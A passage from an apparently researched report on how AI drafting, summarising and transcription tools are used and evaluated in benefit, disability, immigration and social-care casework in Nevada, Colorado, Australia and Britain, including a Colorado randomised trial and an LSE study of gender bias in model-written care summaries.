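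Omissions are harder to challenge. Suppose a Nevadan quits for the same reason as the Colorado care worker, and her manager testifies that she never complained about staffing. She submits a text message showing that she did, but the draft leaves it out and the referee signs it. The manager's testimony may be enough to support the finding that she never complained, so a court could uphold that finding even if the judge would have believed the text message.

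If the two faults from DETR's tests recurred, a court could correct a ruling that applied the wrong law, but it might have to accept findings made without considering a document.

Deference can help the worker as well as the agency. In the Nevada Supreme Court's *Neilsen v. Nevada Employment Security Department* (2005), it protected an employee's benefits against her employer's challenge. Either side can be stuck with a bad finding, so the referee's check of the draft matters more than a similar check on an initial claim, where a full hearing is still to come.

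### Objections and replies

DETR has reasons besides speed for using the tool. In July 2024 it cited "unforeseen staffing shortages", according to Smart Cities Dive, and Stanfield argued that the state could not solve the problem just by hiring because referees need specialised legal knowledge. He also sees the tool as a way to train referees, since it can find provisions they have never used. Sewell has said that accuracy matters because eligible people should get their benefits and because rulings may end up in court.

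State senator Skip Daly doubts that the state will save much time if people still have to check the work, and he expects reviewers to become less careful: "You get used to it, and then you get comfortable with it." Junggab Son, a computer scientist at the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, reviewed the contract and security documents and thought Google's platform was secure, but he also worried that reviewers would trust the drafts too much. Experiments on how people review drafts give this concern some support.

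Driscoll adds that a referee who keeps rejecting drafts becomes the bottleneck in a process designed for speed. DETR's plan to investigate disagreements could add to the pressure to accept drafts, because referees could avoid an inquiry by signing. The investigations are still worth doing, since they could reveal repeated errors. DETR could reduce the pressure by also investigating a random selection of accepted drafts.

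The agency's main answer to critics is that a human reviews everything and the AI never makes the final decision. That establishes who is responsible for the ruling, but the critics asked how carefully that person will check it. Google's reply was further off the point. When asked about automation bias, its spokesperson said the company helps customers "identify and address any potential bias", which sounds like an answer about discrimination.

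The union for state workers, AFSCME Local 4041, objects in principle to using AI in place of employees' judgement and experience. Senator Dina Neal is concerned that appeals go through the system without claimants' consent, and fears that claimants won't know about it. She also distrusts Google's growing control over public data. DETR has responded to the privacy concern, but its safeguards don't give claimants notice or a way to opt out. The agency says that the data stays in the continental United States, that the state controls the encryption keys, and that the contract bars Google from seeing personally identifiable information or using the confidential data for other purposes.

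Amy Perez, who oversaw unemployment modernisation in Colorado and at the US Department of Labor, was more favourable. She told Gizmodo that the system could be worthwhile if it got people paid faster, the agency watched for invented content and referees had enough time to review the drafts thoroughly. She also said that agencies should launch such tools only after establishing that they are at least as good as a human. DETR has not publicly shown that its system meets this standard.

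Neal sponsored a bill in 2025 that would have considerably increased state oversight of AI, but it failed. She plans to introduce another in the 2027 session.

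## Drafting tools in other immigration and welfare agencies

Nevada's system recommends who should win an appeal. Most tools that other agencies have described publicly do smaller jobs, such as answering questions about policy, transcribing hearings or finding the relevant parts of a medical file. Official inventories count all kinds of AI together, so it is hard to tell how many agencies use these tools.

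US federal agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI for 2025, slightly more than double the 1,757 of the year before, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). The health department drove the growth, so the total is a poor guide to AI use in benefit or immigration claims. The term "AI" is also broad. The Social Security Administration, which pays disability and retirement benefits, now calls the technology "super intelligence" and says on its page *Super intelligence at Social Security* that it has used it for more than 20 years, so some of what it counts is much older than today's language models.

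An outside compilation of the entries, AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, counts 445 systems that agencies classed as high-impact. Agencies must test and monitor such systems and give people a way to appeal, but they listed an appeal process for only 16 of them. Many agencies left the safeguard fields blank, which doesn't prove that people have no appeal. A disability claimant, for example, can contest a refusal whatever software the agency used. The inventory is much more useful for finding out that a tool exists than for finding out whether it works.

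### Social Security's tools for disability claims

Social Security's Insight software reviews disability decisions instead of drafting them. It checks an adjudicator's text for roughly 30 kinds of problem. According to the Social Security Administration (2024), adjudicators at the hearing and appeal stages get real-time alerts about possible quality issues, along with reference information for the case. For example, if an adjudicator finds that a claimant can't lift more than ten pounds but refuses her claim because she could work in a warehouse, software of this kind could flag the conflict before the claimant receives the decision.

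This arrangement avoids much of the anchoring problem, because the adjudicator reaches her own view before she sees the software's alerts. If Insight misses an error, she is no worse off than without it, unless she has come to rely on it and checks less herself. But she can probably clear some alerts by rewording a paragraph, which can make a decision easier to defend on appeal without making it more accurate.

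The agency also uses generative AI in HeaRT, a system that records hearings and transcribes them automatically. In March 2025 it was completing the system's national rollout. In its announcement, republished by Mesquite Local News as *Updates Improve Transcript Accuracy and Provide Ongoing Savings* (2025), the agency promised more accurate transcripts and savings of about $5 million a year. A transcription error could mislead whoever reads the transcript on appeal about what the claimant can do, for example if the software turns "I can't stand for ten minutes" into "I can".

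There is less evidence that two other Social Security projects play a role in decisions. The Technology Modernization Fund's *Using artificial intelligence to support disability claim processing* describes federal money for improving the main case processing system and IMAGEN, a system that analyses medical language. The fund describes what the agency hopes to gain but doesn't report results. Social Security also gave its employees a general chatbot in 2025 for writing, summarising, research and coding. The agency intended to use technology to make up for staff cuts, according to Government Executive's *SSA is rolling out a new chatbot for employees* (2025).

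### US immigration agencies and courts

The US citizenship service, USCIS, decides applications for green cards and citizenship. Its parent department, Homeland Security, describes the AI systems in its inventory as decision-support tools, not adjudication systems, according to Alma's *What employers should know about USCIS's use of artificial intelligence*. The systems cover fraud detection, document processing and compliance monitoring. There is no good public evidence that USCIS drafts decisions with a language model, but the phrase "decision support" would not rule it out, since Nevada's tool also fits that description.

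The State Department, whose consular officers decide visa applications abroad, has a tool called StateChat that comes closer to casework. *The US Government's Expanding Use of AI in Immigration Adjudications*, a trade article from Mondaq, says StateChat helps officers interpret internal policy, draft communications and analyse diplomatic cables, and predicts that it will reduce their discretion. Less discretion could make visa decisions more consistent, provided the tool's answers are right. It is unclear whether the "communications" include letters to refused applicants, in which case StateChat may be writing the reasons for refusals, or are only internal emails, which would make it an ordinary office assistant.

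Immigration judges, who work for the Justice Department, decide many US asylum claims. Their courts' policy on generative AI mostly covers its use by people outside the courts. *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence in EOIR Proceedings* (Owen, 2025), a memo by the courts' acting director, neither bans the technology nor requires anyone to disclose using it. It warns lawyers at length about invented citations and allows individual judges, with management's approval, to regulate the use of AI in documents lawyers file.

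The guidance on judges' own use of AI is in a footnote. The courts already prohibited unauthorised AI services on government equipment. According to the footnote, if the department approves some uses, judges must still meet their ethical duties and may face discipline for improper use. The footnote also mentions two federal judges in ordinary courts who withdrew rulings in July 2025 after lawyers questioned their accuracy. Neither judge confirmed that AI was responsible.

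A judge could require an asylum seeker's lawyer to disclose that a language model helped write a brief, but the memo does not require judges to disclose using one to write a ruling. The memo also states that it creates no enforceable rights. Owen expected broader Justice Department guidance by the end of 2025. Applicants could not rely on this policy to find out whether a judge had used a drafting tool, though none of this is evidence that immigration judges use them.

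### Summaries of Australian veterans' claims

Australia's Department of Veterans' Affairs asks applicants before it uses AI on their claims, a step the Home Office has declined to take. The department compensates people for injuries and illnesses connected with military service, and the medical paperwork can be extensive. iTnews' *Veterans' Affairs tests using AI to tackle 82,645 unprocessed claims* describes an early prototype, MyClaims, that extracted specific medical details from these files. The department has since built a Claims Document Reader on GovAI, the Australian government's shared platform for AI tools, and is piloting it with RSL Queensland, a veterans' organisation.

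Veterans choose whether to take part. The Department of Veterans' Affairs' *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Transparency Statement* explains that the consent process covers the tool's purpose, the information it may use and how it handles that information. Trained staff still decide the claims.

The sources are a little less clear about what these staff receive. The department's later version of the statement describes a tool that helps staff "identify, organise and review relevant information" in claim documents. But in *From the Department*, an April 2026 magazine column, Department of Veterans' Affairs officials described a small pilot that uses AI to help prepare summaries for "IL" (initial liability) claims, which concern whether the department accepts that a condition is linked to service. A tool that points a caseworker to a page in a hospital record leads her to read the evidence itself,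 whereas with a summary she may not. If the software overlooks a knee injury from 1998, she is more likely to find it by reading the record than by reading a summary.

Because veterans consent to the tool's use, the department could test it by showing each volunteer the summary of her own claim and asking what is missing. She knows her medical history better than any caseworker. The department has not published accuracy results or said that it plans such a check. Any results it does publish may overstate the tool's accuracy, because veterans who volunteer through a support organisation may have better-organised files than people who claim alone. Consent is also less voluntary if veterans believe that declining will mean a longer wait.

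The department's second tool, CLIKChat, answers staff questions about policy and compensation. It summarises public material from the department's policy library and website and from the Repatriation Medical Authority, the body that sets out which medical causes count as linked to service. The department began trialling it in October 2025. According to iTnews' *DVA trials ChatGPT-based tool with 300 staff*, staff must complete AI training before they use the tool, which runs on GPT-4.1 Mini, a small OpenAI model that is old by late 2026 standards.

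Officials stress that CLIKChat receives no personal data and makes no recommendations. Keeping personal data out protects privacy, but the claim that the tool makes no recommendations is weaker. A caseworker might ask, without naming anyone, whether hearing loss after five years in the artillery can qualify, and the answer could settle the claim she is working on.

Agencies' descriptions of their own tools sometimes need similar scrutiny. The Department of Veterans' Affairs also uses advanced keyword matching to interpret what veterans type when they submit claims online. *Artificial intelligence at DVA*, the department's article for veterans, says that the algorithm does not process any personal information. This seems unlikely unless the system first removes everything that could identify the veteran, because it is hard to describe one's own injury without giving personal information.

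### Disability plans and welfare payments in Australia

The National Disability Insurance Agency, which funds support for disabled Australians through individual plans, goes further, though apparently without a language model. Its staff use machine learning to help create draft plans, according to documents released under freedom of information law and reported in the Guardian by Taylor and Lyons (2025) in *Government using machine learning to help create draft plans for NDIS participants*. The software uses key details from a person's profile to recommend a budget for their first plan, and an official called a delegate makes the decision. The agency said the recommendations speed up the initial analysis, according to *Government Using Machine Learning to Aid in NDIS Planning, Documents Reveal*, a repost of the Guardian's reporting.

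A recommended budget is a single number that covers most of what the applicant wants to know. If the software suggests A$38,000 for a woman who needs help to wash and dress, the delegate has to work out the woman's needs independently or accept a figure that looks about right. The delegate is then in a similar position to the Dutch employee who saw only a score.

In December 2025 the Guardian reported that a computer program would generate the National Disability Insurance Agency's plans, and that staff would have no discretion to amend them, under an overhaul due to start in 2026. The agency's *Freedom of Information request*, a reply to someone seeking documents about the change, quotes the article. The Guardian did not describe the program as a language model, but the report is still relevant to drafting tools because an agency that has grown used to accepting a recommended figure may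 find it easier to remove the person who accepts it.

The National Disability Insurance Agency also gave 300 staff Microsoft's Copilot for six months from January 2024. Staff reported that tasks took 20% less time and gave the tool a 90% satisfaction rating. These figures cover work on documents, emails and policy summaries. Copilot could not access the agency's systems for participants' cases, according to an internal agency briefing, so the trial did not test AI-assisted decisions. In 2025 the agency had not published the AI transparency statement that most federal bodies must produce. Federal policy encouraged it to publish one but did not require it, according to Information Age's *Government agencies fail AI transparency test*.

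Services Australia, the successor to the department that ran Robodebt, has taken the most cautious public position. "We do not use AI to process claims," the agency states in its *Automation and Artificial Intelligence Transparency Statement*, adding that a human makes the final decision wherever AI assists. Ordinary automation has a larger role, writing letters and processing some basic claims with predictable outcomes, according to the agency's *Automation and Artificial Intelligence (AI) use*. A promise about AI would not have stopped Robodebt, which used simple division rather than AI. To its credit, the agency covers both kinds of system in its statement and undertakes to pause either immediately if it stops meeting the agency's requirements.

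The Department of Social Services has adopted a narrower tool with a stricter rule for checking it. In September 2026 it disclosed that AI converts scanned and handwritten applications into searchable text for the National Redress Scheme, which compensates survivors of institutional child sexual abuse. Staff must compare the text with the original before they take any decision or administrative action, and the original remains authoritative, according to APS AI Tracker's *Department of Social Services*. The Home Office has no equivalent rule for its asylum summaries. Converted text is easier to check than a summary because each line should match a line in the original, but the rule also protects the applicant if a caseworker later relies on a misread word.

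### From policy search to proposed outcome

The table orders the tools by how much of the decision they produce. This differs from how much text they write, because a single recommended figure can be almost the entire decision.

| What the caseworker receives | Tools | Published evidence |
|---|---|---|
| An answer about policy | Nava's benefits chatbot, the Home Office's search tool, CLIKChat, StateChat | A randomised trial of Nava's chatbot and a Home Office pilot; no results for the other two |
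| The same evidence in another form | HeaRT transcripts, converted redress applications | An estimate of HeaRT's savings; no error rates |
| A selection or summary of the evidence | The Home Office's summary tool, the veterans' document reader | A Home Office pilot and 203 checks of live summaries; no results for veterans |
| Questions for the applicant | Colorado's tool | A randomised trial |
| A letter, possibly with reasons | The Home Office's planned letter assistant | None |
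| A proposed outcome | Australia's draft disability budgets, Nevada's draft rulings | A 90% accuracy target in Nevada; no test results for either |

Insight doesn't fit into this order because it comments on the whole decision without writing any of it. Canada's tool can't be placed until the immigration department explains which text the tool generated in Kémy Adé's case.

Both randomised trials concern tools that leave the outcome to the caseworker, and there is the least evidence on tools that propose an outcome. This may be partly because answers to policy questions are easier to assess than proposed decisions. Experts can agree in advance on the right answer to a question about income limits, but two competent referees may disagree about whether a worker had good cause to quit. Nevada had to assess its system's drafts despite this difficulty, and could publish the results.

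For both the Home Office's tool and the veterans' document reader, the most useful missing figure is how often a summary leaves out a fact that would have changed the decision. A satisfaction survey can't measure this, because a caseworker who never learns about the omitted fact has no reason to be dissatisfied.

General assistants such as Copilot and Social Security's chatbot are the hardest to evaluate because they have no fixed place in the table. Caseworkers could use the same chatbot to explain a rule, summarise a medical file or draft a refusal. An agency that has measured only how quickly its staff write emails has learned nothing about how the chatbot performs when drafting refusals. It would first have to find out which of these tasks its caseworkers use the chatbot for.

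## A randomised trial of AI-drafted questions in Colorado

Nevada has not published its test results, but those from Colorado's labour department are public. In the randomised trial that Magesh and colleagues reported in March 2026, the tool saved almost no time and did not clearly improve the questions caseworkers wrote. Two easier ways of judging it, asking users and comparing its output with old files, would both have made it look like a success.

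### How the tool drafts questions

The project began at the US Department of Labor. When Zeichner, Perez and colleagues announced it for the department, they described a model for "non-discretionary" work, such as separating claims that need more fact-finding from those that don't. After watching Colorado caseworkers, the researchers decided to help them write follow-up questions instead, a task that takes more judgement.

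In the case of the care worker who quit over unsafe staffing, the caseworker sees her claim and her employer's response on one screen and chooses whether to question her, the employer, both or neither. One model suggests topics, such as "short-staffed night shifts", and a second drafts questions on the topics the caseworker picks. The caseworker can also type an instruction, such as to ask no more than four questions, and can edit, delete or add questions afterwards. If the first model leaves out an important topic, the second will not write a question about it unless the caseworker notices the omission.

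To train the second model, the researchers needed examples of instructions paired with good questions. Colorado's records contained claims and the questions that caseworkers had sent, but no instructions. The researchers therefore gave larger language models a claim and its real questions, and asked for an instruction that could have produced those questions. They used only claims handled by caseworkers whom managers considered among the most experienced, and had a large model tidy the wording of the questions.

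They then fine-tuned a small model (trained it further for one task) on 46,000 of these examples. The model was the version of Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned. The fine-tuned model imitates experienced caseworkers, probably including their blind spots, because its training did not take into account whether a question had led to a correct decision. They built the topic model in much the same way.

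### Why the model ran inside the agency

Colorado required all claim data to stay in a secure computing environment that the state controlled, so the researchers needed open-weight models, which an agency can download and run itself. They used larger models to prepare the training data but ran the tool on a small one, which needs much less hardware.

The Code of Federal Regulations (2021) helps explain why a state would be this careful. It requires states to keep unemployment records confidential if they identify a claimant or employer, or could do so when combined with public information. States may share records with contractors of public officials where state law permits it, so the rules don't forbid outside hosting, and Nevada uses Google's hosting. Colorado's stricter approach meant it did not have to rely on a vendor's safeguards, but it also ruled out the strongest models of the time.

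### How the trial worked

The researchers drew 200 closed claims at random from about 94,000 that began with an employee quitting. They left out any claim that a participating caseworker originally handled. The department chose eight caseworkers based on their interest, availability and their managers' preferences.

Each of the eight caseworkers wrote questions for ten claims a week. The researchers randomly assigned each caseworker to start with or without the tool, then had her switch every week. In this crossover design, every caseworker works both with and without the tool, which suits a small trial because caseworkers differ so much. If the researchers had given the tool to only four of the eight, the four best question-writers could easily have ended up in the same group.

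Four caseworkers received each claim, two with the tool and two without. That should have produced 800 drafts, but the researchers collected 788, because one caseworker was promoted partway through and did not finish.

Six reviewers from the department's quality team and senior management then made 1,598 comparisons between pairs of drafts. Each time, they saw the claim and two sets of questions, without knowing where either set came from, and rated on a five-point scale which set would be better to send. The drafts came from caseworkers with the tool, caseworkers without it, the tool alone, and the department's files, which held the questions it had sent at the time.

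Because reviewers made one overall choice, the researchers did not have to impose their own definition of a good question. But nobody can tell from the results why a reviewer preferred one draft. She may have noticed that it covered a crucial fact, or just liked the cleaner writing.

### Little difference in time or quality

Caseworkers finished their questions 4 seconds faster on average with the tool. The p-value was 0.8, which means that if the tool had no effect, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 80% of the time. The researchers do not state a margin of error, but these two numbers imply one of very roughly half a minute either way. A saving of several minutes per claim is therefore very unlikely, at least for these caseworkers and this tool.

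The tool seemed to help a little with easy claims, where slightly more drafts took under two minutes (p=0.1). On complicated claims, editing used up the time caseworkers had saved. Ho and colleagues describe a similar pattern with older, rule-based software in food assistance. A program that prepared benefit renewals in Connecticut saved time mostly on the simplest cases, and the average wait for a decision went up. Officials thought poor training had led staff to distrust the program and redo its work.

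The clearest effect in Colorado was that caseworkers asked more questions when they followed up, averaging 4.3 with the tool and 3.8 without it (p=0.002). They followed up on 87% of claims either way, so the tool did not lead them to question more people unnecessarily. The extra questions are worthwhile if they save a second round of letters, but otherwise they are a small burden on the claimant or employer. The reviewers gave little sign that the extra questions were worthwhile, as they had no clear preference across 750 comparisons between questions written with and without the tool (p=0.37).

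Caseworkers used 22% of the tool's drafts unchanged, edited most of the rest and discarded about 1%. Reviewers strongly preferred the edited versions to the originals (p<0.001, 202 comparisons). Magesh and colleagues conclude that there was no evidence of automation bias, the tendency to accept a tool's output uncritically.

That conclusion is reasonable but limited, because the trial was not a hard test. A caseworker can reword four questions without noticing that a fifth is missing. The researchers did not plant errors in the drafts, so they could not calculate what share of errors caseworkers caught. The caseworkers also did not have to hurry through a backlog.

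### Why a before-and-after comparison would have misled

The comparisons with the department's old questions look much better for the tool:

| Comparison | Reviewers' preference | Number of comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Tool alone against the old questions | Tool 54%, old questions 31%, equal 14% | 90 |
| Trial caseworkers without the tool against the old questions | Caseworkers 56%, old questions 26% | 105 |
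| Trial caseworkers with the tool against those without | No clear difference | 750 |

Suppose Colorado had run a simpler pilot with no control group. The eight caseworkers would have used the tool to write new questions for closed claims, and the department's quality team would have compared these with the original questions. The team would very likely have preferred the new ones. The department would then have announced that the tool improved its questions, with blind expert ratings to support the claim.

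The researchers do not report how drafts written with the tool compared with the old questions. Unaided drafts beat the old questions by 30 percentage points (56% against 26%), and reviewers rated drafts written with and without the tool about equally, so drafts written with it would presumably have won by a similar margin. Anyone running the simpler pilot would credit the tool with all 30 points. But in the real trial, caseworkers without the tool achieved the same improvement, so the tool can't have been the reason for it. The tool's effect is the difference between the two groups, which was too small to detect.

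Something that both groups shared must have improved the questions, and the researchers suggest three possibilities. The eight caseworkers may have been better than average, since the department did not choose them at random. They also worked without time pressure, on a screen that gathered the relevant information in one place. And they may have taken more care because they knew they were in a study (the Hawthorne effect). The trial can't separate these explanations, and all three may have contributed.

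The first row of the table is harder to dismiss. Neither the Hawthorne effect nor a light workload affects a language model, so neither can explain why its unedited drafts beat the old questions. This is some evidence, though fairly weak, that the tool wrote better questions than the department's busy staff had. Magesh and colleagues write that the model "significantly outperformed" the old questions, but the p-value was 0.1, which misses the usual threshold of 0.05. Polished writing may also account for some of the preference, because the researchers had tidied the questions they trained the model on.

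They argue that the tool would probably help in practice, especially when a surge in claims forces an agency to hire inexperienced staff. This is the strongest argument for the tool, and it could well be right, because rushing makes caseworkers' questions worse but doesn't affect the model's drafts. But rushed caseworkers would also have less time to edit those drafts, and the drafts were as good as unaided work only because caseworkers edited them. Only a trial on live claims in which some caseworkers don't use the tool could settle this.

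The researchers also suggest that the model on its own performs about as well as an experienced caseworker in ideal conditions. That seems too generous, because they mention later, without giving a figure, that reviewers preferred the unaided caseworkers' questions to the model's.

### Satisfied users and an award

All eight caseworkers called the tool very or somewhat useful. Six said they would use it regularly if they had it, and the other two said sometimes. Five rated its draft questions very good or excellent. On these answers alone, a department would have had a strong case for adopting the tool.

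Only half of the caseworkers thought the tool saved them time, and this more specific question gave a more accurate picture than general satisfaction did. People can have good reasons to like a tool that doesn't speed them up. Several caseworkers described the drafts as a useful starting point, and editing may be less tiring than writing from scratch. But agencies usually justify buying these tools on grounds of speed or accuracy, and general satisfaction is a poor measure of either. Magesh and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which programmers with an AI assistant wrote less secure code but were more confident that it was secure.

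In 2026 the project won an award for AI pilots from the Center for Civic Futures, a nonprofit. According to Stanford Law School's *Stanford RegLab and Colorado Labor Department Receive Award for AI Adjudication Tool*, the project stood out for its commitment to evidence and evaluation. It deserved the praise, since the researchers published a disappointing result about a tool they had built themselves, though the announcement does not mention that result.

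The trial's main finding was that the tool produced no meaningful gain in speed, and the trial did not measure decisions. Yet *Colorado Puts AI to the Test for Unemployment Claims*, a page from Arnold Ventures, one of the trial's funders, refers to "a tool that speeds up unemployment decisions" and suggests that the published evidence gives other states reason to trust it.

### Does the tool make caseworkers more consistent?

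The most hopeful finding is that the tool may narrow differences between caseworkers. Two of them said that it often helped them find topics they would otherwise have missed. They asked 1.1 more questions on average when they used it, and reviewers strongly preferred the questions they wrote with it (p<0.001, 96 comparisons). Reviewers rated the pair's unaided questions well below those of their colleagues, but this gap disappeared when the pair used the tool. Magesh and colleagues take this as a sign that the tool may reduce "benefits roulette".

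The idea is plausible, because a list of suggested topics should help most where a caseworker tends to overlook things. But the finding comes from only two people. The small p-value suggests that these two wrote better questions with the tool, but it gives little reason to expect the same of other caseworkers. All 96 comparisons used the same two people's work, so they reveal much less about caseworkers in general than a comparison covering 96 people would.

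The researchers also grouped the caseworkers by a survey answer rather than by a measure of skill taken before the trial. They compared the two who answered "often" with five others, which leaves one of the eight unaccounted for. There are 21 ways to pick two people out of seven, so even if survey answers had nothing to do with who benefited, these two would be the two who gained most about one time in 21, or close to 5% of the time. That is the strongest result a group this size could give on whether the answers predict who benefits.

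The two findings about this pair are also not independent. If by chance they had a few bad weeks without the tool, that alone would make their unaided questions look worse than their colleagues' and make the tool appear to help them.

In their discussion, the researchers suggest that the tool may help less experienced caseworkers. They report no evidence that these two were less experienced, and they describe the eight as relatively experienced overall. An agency could test the idea by recruiting several dozen new caseworkers and measuring how much their questions vary with and without the tool, though more uniform questions might not lead to more uniform decisions.

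### Questions that nobody answered

Because the claims were closed, nobody answered the questions. In the care worker's case, a good question might prompt her to send the text message in which she warned her manager, which might win her the claim. The trial assessed only whether a reviewer judged the questions to be good. It did not measure whether the tool would lead to more correct decisions, fewer wrongful refusals or fewer appeals.

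The trial could also have missed the tool's main benefit. Fact-finding is slow mostly because the caseworker has to wait for replies. If better questions made a second round unnecessary, the care worker might get her money a week or two earlier. The researchers say future studies should measure the number of rounds, the time to a decision and the appeal rate.

All the claims in the trial came from people who had quit their jobs, so the results may not apply to people dismissed for misconduct. The researchers made sure the sample included claimants of different races, ethnicities, genders and preferred languages, but they do not report results for these groups separately. A tool could make no difference on average and still write worse questions for people whose claims are brief or in imperfect English.

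### What a newer model might change

The trial used an old model, a version of Llama 3, which Meta released in April 2024 (Meta, 2024). According to figures from the research group Epoch AI, that version scores 30% on a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science, where guessing would get 25%. An open model of about the same size from May 2025 scores 61%.

A privacy rule like Colorado's also limits an agency less now. In May 2026 Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of about four months since January. The strongest open-weight models need far more hardware than an 8-billion-parameter model, but an agency that must keep its data in-house can still choose from much better models than Colorado could.

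A science test is only a rough guide to how well a fine-tuned model writes questions about why someone left a job. But editing the drafts used up the time that Colorado's caseworkers might have saved, and a better model's drafts would probably need less editing. The trial is therefore good evidence about this tool but weak evidence about what a current one would achieve.

The department could answer part of the question at little cost. It could ask a current model to draft questions for the same 200 claims, then ask its quality team to compare them blind with the questions that caseworkers wrote without help. The caseworkers' questions would be a demanding standard because, unlike the old questions, they come from people who had time to think. To find out whether the newer model saves time, the department would need caseworkers to use it.

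## Errors in AI-written case records and assessments

In *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (2025), Sam Rickman, a researcher at the London School of Economics (LSE), compares the unedited summaries that language models write when the same care notes describe a man and when they describe a woman. Google's Gemma, one of the two newer models in the study, tended to make the woman's needs sound less serious.

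### The same notes about a man and a woman

The notes came from a London council, where social workers who assess an older person write a short description of that person's needs. Rickman took descriptions of 200 to 500 words from the council's records for 2010 to 2020 and used a language model to rewrite each one with the sex changed. For example, an 87-year-old Mrs Smith who couldn't move around her flat unaided became an 87-year-old Mr Smith with the same problem. Rickman dropped pairs whose sentences no longer matched and cases where sex affects the facts, such as a history of mastectomy or domestic violence, which left 617 pairs.

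Four models summarised both versions of every portrait at six length settings, producing 29,616 summaries. Google's T5 and Meta's BART dated from 2019. Gemma, with 7 billion parameters, and Llama 3, in the same 8-billion-parameter size that Colorado used, came out in 2024. Since the two versions differ only in the person's sex, any consistent difference between their summaries must come from the model.

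In one pair of summaries, Gemma listed the man's "delirium, a chest infection, and Covid 19" but mentioned only "subsequent health complications" for the woman. In another, it described the 84-year-old man as having a complex medical history, poor mobility and no care package, and the woman as "independent and able to maintain her personal care". Across all the summaries, Gemma used "unable" 373 times for men and 276 times for women, "complex" 167 times for men and 105 times for women, and "disabled" 18 times for men and once for women. It also used about 5% more physical health terms and 8% more mental health terms for men than for women.

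Llama 3 showed no significant difference between men and women on any of Rickman's measures. The two 2019 models showed some differences. BART added a sentence about a woman's "unwise decisions" about her care that was missing from the man's summary. So not all language models show this bias, though Llama 3 may still be biased in other tasks. Rickman cites a study that found more gender bias in Llama 3 when it summarised Wikipedia content.

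A September 2026 commentary, *Sex and gender in digital mental health*, describes the Gemma result as women's physical problems turning into "emotional sensitivity and anxiety". Rickman's figures don't support this. Gemma mentioned mental health more often for men, and BART was the model that used "emotional" more for women.

The gap came mostly from omissions. Rickman searched all the summaries for 54 medical terms and found only 18 that were absent from the original notes. The search would have missed other inventions, such as a daughter who doesn't exist, but the result makes it unlikely that Gemma was adding illnesses to the men's summaries.

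### Why no single file reveals the difference

A social worker who checks the woman's summary against the case notes will find that the woman did have health complications after a fall, so the sentence is true, though vague. The social worker could see what is wrong with it only by comparing it with the summary of an otherwise identical man, which her files do not contain.

The differences are also small in one person's workload. Gemma wrote 3,702 summaries for each sex. Even if "complex" never appeared twice in the same summary, it appeared in only 4.5% of the men's summaries and 2.8% of the women's. Someone who reads a hundred summaries a year could not notice a gap of fewer than two, especially because real clients also differ in health.

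Even if a woman obtained a male version of her own file, she could not easily tell whether her sex had affected the summary. Models vary their wording from one run to the next, so a single pair of summaries might differ by chance. Rickman could attribute the pattern to sex only because it persisted over hundreds of pairs.

Councils award care according to need, so weaker descriptions of women's needs could plausibly lead to women receiving less care. Rickman did not show the summaries to social workers to test this, but expects that meeting the person would correct some of the first impression a summary gives, though probably not all of it.

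The study tested no model released after 2024, and both of its 2024 models are small. It is also unclear which models councils use, according to LSE's *AI tools risk downplaying women’s health needs in social care*. A current model would probably leave out fewer diagnoses, but it would not necessarily be fairer, since Gemma showed larger differences than models five years older. Rickman published the code and about 400 synthetic case notes, so a council or software company could repeat the test on its own model without using anyone's records.

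### AI transcription in social work

British social workers increasingly use tools that record and transcribe conversations, then turn the transcripts into case notes. The most common appears to be Magic Notes, which 85 councils use, according to Community Care's *AI tool improves direct work in adult social care despite accuracy concerns*. In November 2026 the Department of Health and Social Care published guidance to encourage the use of AI in social care (*New AI guidance to cut paperwork and free more time for care*).

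The Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the effects of AI on society, studied these tools for its February 2026 report *Scribe and Prejudice*. Its researchers did 39 interviews across 17 councils in England and Scotland between spring and autumn 2025, according to a summary by CASCAIDr (2026), an organisation that works on the legal rights of people who need care. Most interviewees were social workers who had used the tools. The researchers also spoke to managers who bought or evaluated them and to technical experts, as Oliver Bruff of the institute said in CELCIS's webinar on children's care, *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?*

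One AI-written note recorded suicidal thoughts that the client had never mentioned, but the social worker caught the error before it reached the council's system. Professional Social Work Magazine's *Social workers at risk of legal action over AI inaccuracies* quotes other social workers who found "gibberish", wrong names and, in a child's file, somebody talking about their cat. Bruff described a record that dwelt on pets or the weather instead of a child's distress at her parents' arguments. The tools also misheard some accents and dialects, and wrote about people in a stiff, clinical style. One social worker called the language about children in her care "horrific" and spent a long time rewriting it.

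Most of the social workers were still enthusiastic. Some halved the time they spent on documents, while others saved only two or three minutes here and there. One could see four times as many people in a month, and another stopped working at weekends. Several said they listened better because they no longer had to take notes. Stephen Morgan, who runs social work in Dumfries and Galloway, told the CELCIS webinar that a pilot there had saved staff up to nine hours a week on administration. These are mostly users' own estimates, and similar estimates in Colorado proved too optimistic. Once the tool has been in full use for a year, Morgan plans to repeat an earlier study of how his staff spend their time.

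The interviews show what kinds of error occur but not how often. They also overrepresent errors that people notice, since a social worker is more likely to notice and remember an invented suicide risk than a missing sentence. This may be why the interviewees described so much invented content, while Rickman's comparison found mostly omissions, although the tasks also differed.

The researchers also didn't measure how accurate social workers' own notes are. In *Scribe and prejudice?*, Parker (2026), an associate director at the institute, concedes that the tools, used responsibly, may produce records as good as or better than those of an overstretched social worker. The interviews covered products such as Magic Notes and Microsoft's Copilot, not particular model versions, so they can't show whether newer models make fewer of these errors.

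Some errors become impossible to check later. Newcastle City Council requires staff to review the Magic Notes transcript and correct omissions and errors before they paste a note into the case system. The rule is sensible, but the software also produces the transcript. If the software turned "my son never visits" into "my son visits", the note would match the transcript. The social worker might remember the conversation that afternoon, but probably not when she gives evidence in court months later. The recording may be gone by then, because councils don't keep the original audio, according to The Transparency Project's *How far can CoPilot be used in writing social work assessments* (2026).

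### What counts as a basic need

A model can get every fact right and still assess a person differently from another expert. In Poland, a disability board decides whether someone needs constant or long-term help because their capacity to live independently is substantially limited. If the board decides that they do, the family may get enough support for a parent to leave work and become a carer. Wodziński, Wodzińska and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Reproduce Human Reductionist Bias and Decision Inconsistency*, put this question to 18 physicians, 17 psychologists and seven language models, using fictional descriptions of people with conditions such as autism, ADHD and dyslexia.

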